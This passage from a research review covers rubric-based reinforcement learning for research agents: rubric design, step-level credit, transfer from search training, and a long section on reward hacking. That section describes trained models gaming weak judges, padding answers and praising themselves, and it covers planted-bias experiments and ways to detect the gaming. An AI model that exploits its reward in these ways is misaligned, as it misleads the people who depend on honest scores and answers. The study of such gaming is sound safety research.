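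The researchers then trained Tongyi DeepResearch with different rubrics, keeping the rest of the system the same. It scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench before this training, 42.9 after training with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the learned ones. This is the largest effect of changing only the rubric in any of these studies. The general rubric also helped a little, although its scores didn't predict which of two good reports the experts preferred. Its scores may still have separated good reports from the poor ones an agent writes early in training.

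The experts considered usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the request. The researchers list factual accuracy among the qualities that remain hard to assess, and the judge that gave the DeepResearch Bench scores doesn't open the sources. The score of 49.3 therefore shows that the reports came closer to what readers prefer, but not that they contained fewer errors.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that writing a good rubric is itself a research task. Before training, a model searches repeatedly to find out what a good answer needs and what mistakes are common. It then turns its notes into yes-or-no criteria. For the airport question, it might learn that consultants often count the same spending twice, and require that a report not repeat their totals without mentioning the double counting. The reward is the share of criteria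 a report meets, so every criterion counts equally.

Mei and colleagues trained copies of one 8-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 requests per round and changed only the source of the rubrics. Training with rubrics that GPT-5 researched and wrote raised the score on DeepResearch Bench from 39.4 to 43.0, slightly above the 42.6 reached with rubrics from existing benchmarks. The GPT-5 rubrics also don't need experts. The experiment doesn't show how much the research itself helped, because it didn't test rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for the same requests without searching.

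When the trained model wrote its own rubrics, its DeepResearch Bench score after three rounds was 39.5, almost the same as at the start. But it improved on ResearchQA, from 69.9 to 72.4, and on multiple-choice tests of expert knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter model is probably too weak to identify what its own reports lack.

### Credit for individual steps

All of these rewards apply to the finished report, and GRPO gives every step in a run the same advantage. If an agent wastes five searches and still writes a good report, training makes those searches more likely. Training also discourages the search that found the crucial regional study if the agent then misreports it.

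*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) uses the rubric to reward the steps as well. Whenever the agent opens a page, a judge compares it with what the agent has already found for each criterion and gives 0 if the page adds nothing, 0.2 for partial new support and 0.5 for valuable new evidence. A program adds up these scores, to a maximum of 1 per step, and records the new evidence for the next comparison.

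On the airport question, the agent might earn 0.5 for opening the first consultant's study, which gives a job estimate. Opening a second study with the same estimate would earn nothing. Opening the regional study that found no benefit would earn 0.5 towards a different criterion. The search that led to that study would also get credit, because a search is rewarded for what the agent gains from opening its results. If the agent never opens a result, the search still earns 0.1 for each criterion that the result's snippet supports. Zhan and colleagues found that agents tend to favour repeated material, and these rewards give the agent a reason to look beyond it.

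The program normalises these credits across all the research steps in a group of attempts, giving each step $t$ of attempt $i$ its own advantage $A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}$. Training then uses

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = A^{\text{report}}_i + A^{\text{step}}_{i,t}$$

for research steps and $A^{\text{report}}_i$ alone for writing the report.

Dr.Credit averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks. The control agent, which had the same starting model, data, report reward and number of training steps but no step credit, averaged 58.2. Most of the benefit depended on taking into account the evidence the agent had already found. On three of the benchmarks, removing step credit lowered scores by 3.5 points, and keeping it but ignoring earlier evidence lowered them by 3.0.

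Dr.Credit also needed fewer steps. With at most eight research steps it scored 67.7 on held-out requests, while the control peaked at 66.4 with twelve. Training took 64 hours instead of 75 despite the extra judging, partly because the runs became shorter.

The 3.5-point gain may be somewhat overstated, because the final design was the best of five that Zhu and colleagues compared on the same benchmarks. The simplest version, which gave credit only for opening pages, averaged 59.7, still 1.5 points above the control.

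### Does search skill carry over to reports?

Shao and colleagues argue that training on short answers doesn't extend to realistic reports, and their average scores appear to support this. DR Tulu averaged 63.7, while two small agents trained on short answers, Search-R1 and ASearcher, averaged 14.9 and 10.3. WebExplorer averaged 44.4 and Tongyi DeepResearch 50.0. However, the scores on ScholarQA-CS2 show that these agents fell short in different ways.

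| Agent | Coverage | Relevance | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 9.7 | 79.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WebExplorer | 78.6 | 91.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 89.5 | 96.4 | 0 | 0 |
| DR Tulu | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

On one of the four benchmarks, Tongyi DeepResearch matched DR Tulu on content but lost half the marks because it doesn't produce citations. Excluding that benchmark reduces DR Tulu's average lead from 13.7 points to 4.8. Missing citations matter a great deal to a reader who needs to check a report, but a system that omits them may still be able to gather and combine evidence.

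Answer length explains another part of the gap. WebThinker, a 32-billion-parameter agent that the study also places in this group, wrote only about 92 tokens per answer on ScholarQA-CS2. When it ran inside a program that had it draft and edit a full report, it wrote about 4,400, and its average score on the four benchmarks rose from 28.9 to 50.2. The model was the same in both cases, so the lower score mostly reflects its short answers.

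The preference study gives more direct evidence that search skill carries over to report writing. Tongyi DeepResearch was built from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model. With a simple search loop and no rubric training, the general model scored 35.0 on DeepResearch Bench and Tongyi scored 40.5. After both received the same training with learned rubrics, they scored 41.0 and 45.2. Tongyi kept most of its lead, which fell from 5.5 points to 4.2, although its earlier training differed in more ways than the use of short answers.

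Search training and report training still produce different strengths. The Ohio State researchers applied QUEST's method to the same general model, which allows a comparison with Tongyi at equal size.

| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mind2Web 2 (cited answers) | 16.7 | 28.6 |
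| DeepResearch Bench | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | 56.3 | 74.1 |

QUEST-30B is better than Tongyi at reports and at answers that need citations, but worse at finding single facts. It learned partly by imitating traces from Tongyi, an agent trained for search, so search training also contributed to QUEST's reports.

Fine-tuning on both reports and short answers seems to work better than using only one. When Shao and colleagues removed reports from DR Tulu's fine-tuning data, scores fell substantially on all four report benchmarks. Removing the short answers lowered scores on ScholarQA-CS2 and a short-answer test, but left the other three report benchmarks about the same. Fine-tuning on just 5% of the mixed set, or about 800 traces, produced large gains on reports.

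In *Search More, Think Less* (2026), the OPPO AI Agent Team fine-tuned an agent on both single-answer questions and report writing, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The agent scored 48.6% on BrowseComp and 45.9 on DeepResearch Bench. It probably learned to write reports from the fine-tuning examples, which came from GPT-5, and it could still write competent ones after the reinforcement learning.

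Training on reports can also improve short answers. Reinforcement learning on reports alone raised DR Tulu's average on three short-answer tests from 58.0 to 62.4. But the QUEST researchers measured a success rate of 1.6% for DR Tulu on Mind2Web 2, where an answer must satisfy many conditions and cite its sources.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Shao and colleagues make. Training on short answers helps an agent write reports by teaching it to find evidence, but it doesn't teach the agent to write at length, cite its sources or decide what to include. The agent needs some example reports to learn those skills.

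### When the reward resembles the test

An agent may score well on a benchmark because its training used similar criteria. QUEST is the clearest case, because its reward uses the same four qualities and relative score as DeepResearch Bench. A rise on that benchmark therefore partly reflects practice at the same kind of test. LiveResearchBench is a more independent check, and QUEST-30B's lead over Tongyi is even larger there. But the two benchmarks rank the QUEST agents differently. The 35-billion-parameter version leads the 30-billion one by 48.2 to 45.3 on DeepResearch Bench and trails it by 68.2 to 74.1 on LiveResearchBench.

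DR Tulu's training rewarded citations directly, and citations account for much of its lead on ScholarQA-CS2. In a separate test on genetic diseases, the reports were judged by GPT-4.1, which had also written the training criteria. Any flaw in GPT-4.1's standard for a good report could therefore have raised both the reward and the test score.

Dr.Credit separates the training judge from the benchmark judges most clearly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supplied the rewards, while Gemini and DeepSeek models judged the three outside benchmarks. Step credit added 3.2 points on held-out requests from the training collection and 2.9 to 4.4 points on the outside benchmarks. If the agent had only learned to score well with the training judge, the gains should have been smaller on the outside benchmarks. The judges could still share a bias, such as the preference for polished writing that Zhao and colleagues suspected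 in two other models.

Scores from different studies are a poor guide to which method is best. DR Tulu's score on DeepResearch Bench is 43.4 in its own paper, 45.5 in *QUEST*, 42.9 with Dr.Credit's search tools, and 35.5 in tests by Mei and colleagues, who used a simulated search engine. That ten-point range is wider than any gain these studies got from changing the rubric alone.

A rising reward is not enough to show that training is working. Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training did not necessarily mean higher benchmark scores.

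## How training against rubrics can be gamed

A rubric reward can rise because the model has learned which faults its judge overlooks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) predicts that rubrics will make such gaming harder, because a list of separate criteria leaves fewer loopholes than one overall mark. But the model can still game the reward if the judge misapplies a criterion or the list omits something that matters.

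### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. They did two training runs in each field, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions, and three stronger judges that had no influence on the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers with the same rubrics.

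The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. For criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous check, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel judges reject it. Adding up over all the test questions, the exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3. The exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. If one panel judge had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero.

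With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In repeats of the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The models trained with a weak judge did improve at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end. On HealthBench, an outside test of health answers, the model trained with the weak judge also rose, from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%, still well above its starting point. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. The paper reports that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the paper's scores give 19%.

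Some of the exploitation rate is ordinary judge error. A judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit a few criteria at every check, and as real progress slows, those mistakes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria. But random mistakes alone wouldn't keep raising the training reward after the panel's score had peaked, so the model must also have learned to produce answers that the weak judge overrates.

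The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a single panel judge can veto a rejection. But when they compared the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, the panel's unanimous verdicts and the strong training judge both scored about 80 out of 100 on an F1-based measure. Some of the 15% to 28% that remained with the strong judge may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

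### The mistakes that earn undeserved credit

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each, and the researchers grouped the explanations into three kinds of mistake.

In 36% of the cases, the judge credited a criterion that the answer met only in part. On the airport question, for example, the report might give a job estimate without the method behind it when the criterion required both. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state. A report might mention that consultants wrote a study, and the judge might count this as the required warning that the airport had paid for it. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related topic in place of the required one, such as a paragraph on regional growth when the criterion was about whether the airport had caused it.

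The most common mistake occurred even though the grading instructions were to give credit only if every part of a criterion was met. The weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the mistakes come from the difficulty of applying rubrics rather than from one model's particular weaknesses. One reservation is that GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and its instructions assumed that the training judge had given undeserved credit.

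### When a better judge doesn't help

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. A panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

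Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers also ran the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Medical questions: original | Trained | HealthBench: original | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
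| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics, and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a stated fact, a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could mislead.

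During training, answers met more of the criteria that check whether something is present (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of those that check whether faults are avoided (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. The model seems to have made more mistakes largely because it made more claims, and rewarding the share of claims that are correct would not discourage it from adding claims.

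The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics that gave more weight to faults. They suggest that the damage was smaller on HealthBench because its rubrics are more balanced. That can't explain the smaller fall in the ratings, since those judges saw no rubric and the model had trained on the same rubrics as before. The judges also had instructions to rate an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the original model, and no doctors compared the answers.

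Each configuration also had only one training run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses this limitation with three runs at each of two model sizes, on clinical consultations. Judges without a rubric again preferred the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna in nearly all.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers don't know which of a judge's many preferences a model has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they choose the preference themselves. One judge gives a normal score, $J_{\text{clean}}$. Another checks only for a planted feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The model trains on

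$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

so the researchers can see whether it is gaining from better answers or from the bonus. The bonus is large, since they count a clean score above 0.5 as success.

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was trained on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with a reward bonus for planted features of four kinds: particular words, a fixed structure, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which this began and the model's later score on a test in the same field.

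| Planted feature | Instructions: start | Test score | Health: start | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Fixed structure | 301 | 27.3 | Not exploited | – |
| Blessings | Not exploited | – | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 31.7 and 42.8. Exploiting any of the three biases on the instruction tasks therefore left the model worse than it was before training, as did exploiting self-praise on the health questions.

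Wang and colleagues argue that a model finds a loophole sooner if the feature it can exploit already tends to accompany good answers, because training then reinforces both together. In the first 60 steps on the instruction tasks, the odds of self-praise in a successful answer were only about half those in an unsuccessful one, and the model took longest to exploit self-praise. The order in which the model exploited the biases fits this explanation in both fields, but with only three exploited biases in each, the match could be a coincidence.

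Models can also learn to praise their own answers when no one has deliberately introduced the habit. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that first imitated answers written to satisfy rubrics and then trained on science rubrics. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for remarks about their own correctness, structure or compliance with the rubric. When the same judge regraded those answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model, which had first learned from a teacher's feedback on its own answers instead, had 1.7% of its answers flagged, and its score barely fell.

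### Stopping in time

If quality peaks partway through a run, a developer can stop there, but the training judge's score doesn't show where the peak is. Asking three leading models to mark every checkpoint does, at a price. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They show the model a rubric, have it write ten answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. With $\ell$ for the average log-probability per token, the gap is

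$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}.$$

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see it. In each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the panel's score came from the same rubrics, so a developer can't use the gap to detect padding that the rubric itself rewards.

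Wang and colleagues instead built an agent that reads samples of a model's answers from different points in training and looks for new habits, without seeing the clean score. The best version's estimate of when gaming began was off by an average of 20 steps, while two simpler monitors that checked fixed samples missed the gaming in three of the six runs. All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

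### Hiding part of the rubric

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe gaming as overfitting to one fixed version of the criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a remedy that follows from this view, which was to remove some of the criteria at random at each training step. They removed the same criteria for every answer to a question so that the scores stayed comparable. A model that has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary then earns nothing for it whenever the criterion on organisation is missing.

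They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the models' answers to separate tests. The table gives Claude's peak scores for the 8-billion-parameter model and its average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medical: peak | Late average | Science: peak | Late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
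| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have scored ten points higher than the late average with dropout. On the medical test, removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, and so did giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most.

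A variant called Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together, so that no near-copy of a removed criterion keeps rewarding the same habit. It added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Most of these results come from single runs, and in the one setting that was repeated, the results differed between runs. On medical questions, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.2 without dropout. With half the criteria removed, it averaged 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in a second, about the same as without dropout. The reported 2.8-point advantage of Block Dropout in that setting comes from comparing the later run of each method. In the earlier pair, Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind.

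Dropout also removes presence criteria and penalties in proportion, so the balance of the rubric stays about the same and padding may remain a problem. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes more of the reward by having an agent revise the whole scoring system during training, including the method for combining marks. The trained models beat their starting point by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in role-play.

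### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loopholes in rubrics before training begins. For example, if a question asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In their system, RubricArmor, one model writes a flawed answer of this kind, and another, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is serious. A third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

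Across nine sets of paired answers, a judge using the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly changed. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on general chat requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, models trained with these rubrics had length-adjusted win rates 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than those trained with the best competing rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fairly describe this as indirect evidence against gaming, since they didn't compare the training reward with a stronger judge's score as training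 went on.

### Agents that search the web

All these experiments used small models that wrote from memory, without searching the web. The main models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and most answered medical or science questions. In the science test used for Rubric Dropout, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models met fewer than 1% of the citation criteria, so the results provide almost no evidence about how an agent learns to use sources.

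The judges would probably make the same mistakes on reports, because report rubrics also contain criteria with several parts, and a long report gives the judge more passages to mistake for the one that meets a criterion. The incentive to add content should also carry over wherever most of the reward is for including things. The extra content may do less harm in reports, because people who ask for a research report expect a long one.

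The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. An agent can look up a fact that a small model would have to guess, and its reward often covers more than the rubric. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, adds smaller rewards for format, citation quality and searching, as Shao and colleagues did for DR Tulu. These additions should discourage some invented claims, but agents may be able to game them too. QUEST's reward doesn't penalise individual uncited claims, so an agent could meet a content criterion with an uncited guess. An agent rewarded for searching could run searches it doesn't need. Both are predictions from the reward formulas, not observed behaviour.

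There is some direct evidence that research agents exploit their rewards. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) finds that search agents trained only on answer keys take shortcuts and that the reward doesn't penalize invented statements, so an answer key doesn't prevent gaming either. To address this, it adds a rubric that checks the supporting facts and citations. For reports, the closest evidence is DR Tulu's use of negative criteria, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes as a way to close loopholes as the agent finds them. The need for such criteria suggests that report-writing agents find loopholes, but it doesn't show how much of their reward comes from them.

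In the weak-judge runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had peaked. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* presents a steadily rising rubric reward as a demonstration that the agent is learning effectively, but the reward alone can't rule out the same problem. To check, StepFun would need reports from several points in training to be scored by a judge that opened the cited pages and had no part in the reward.
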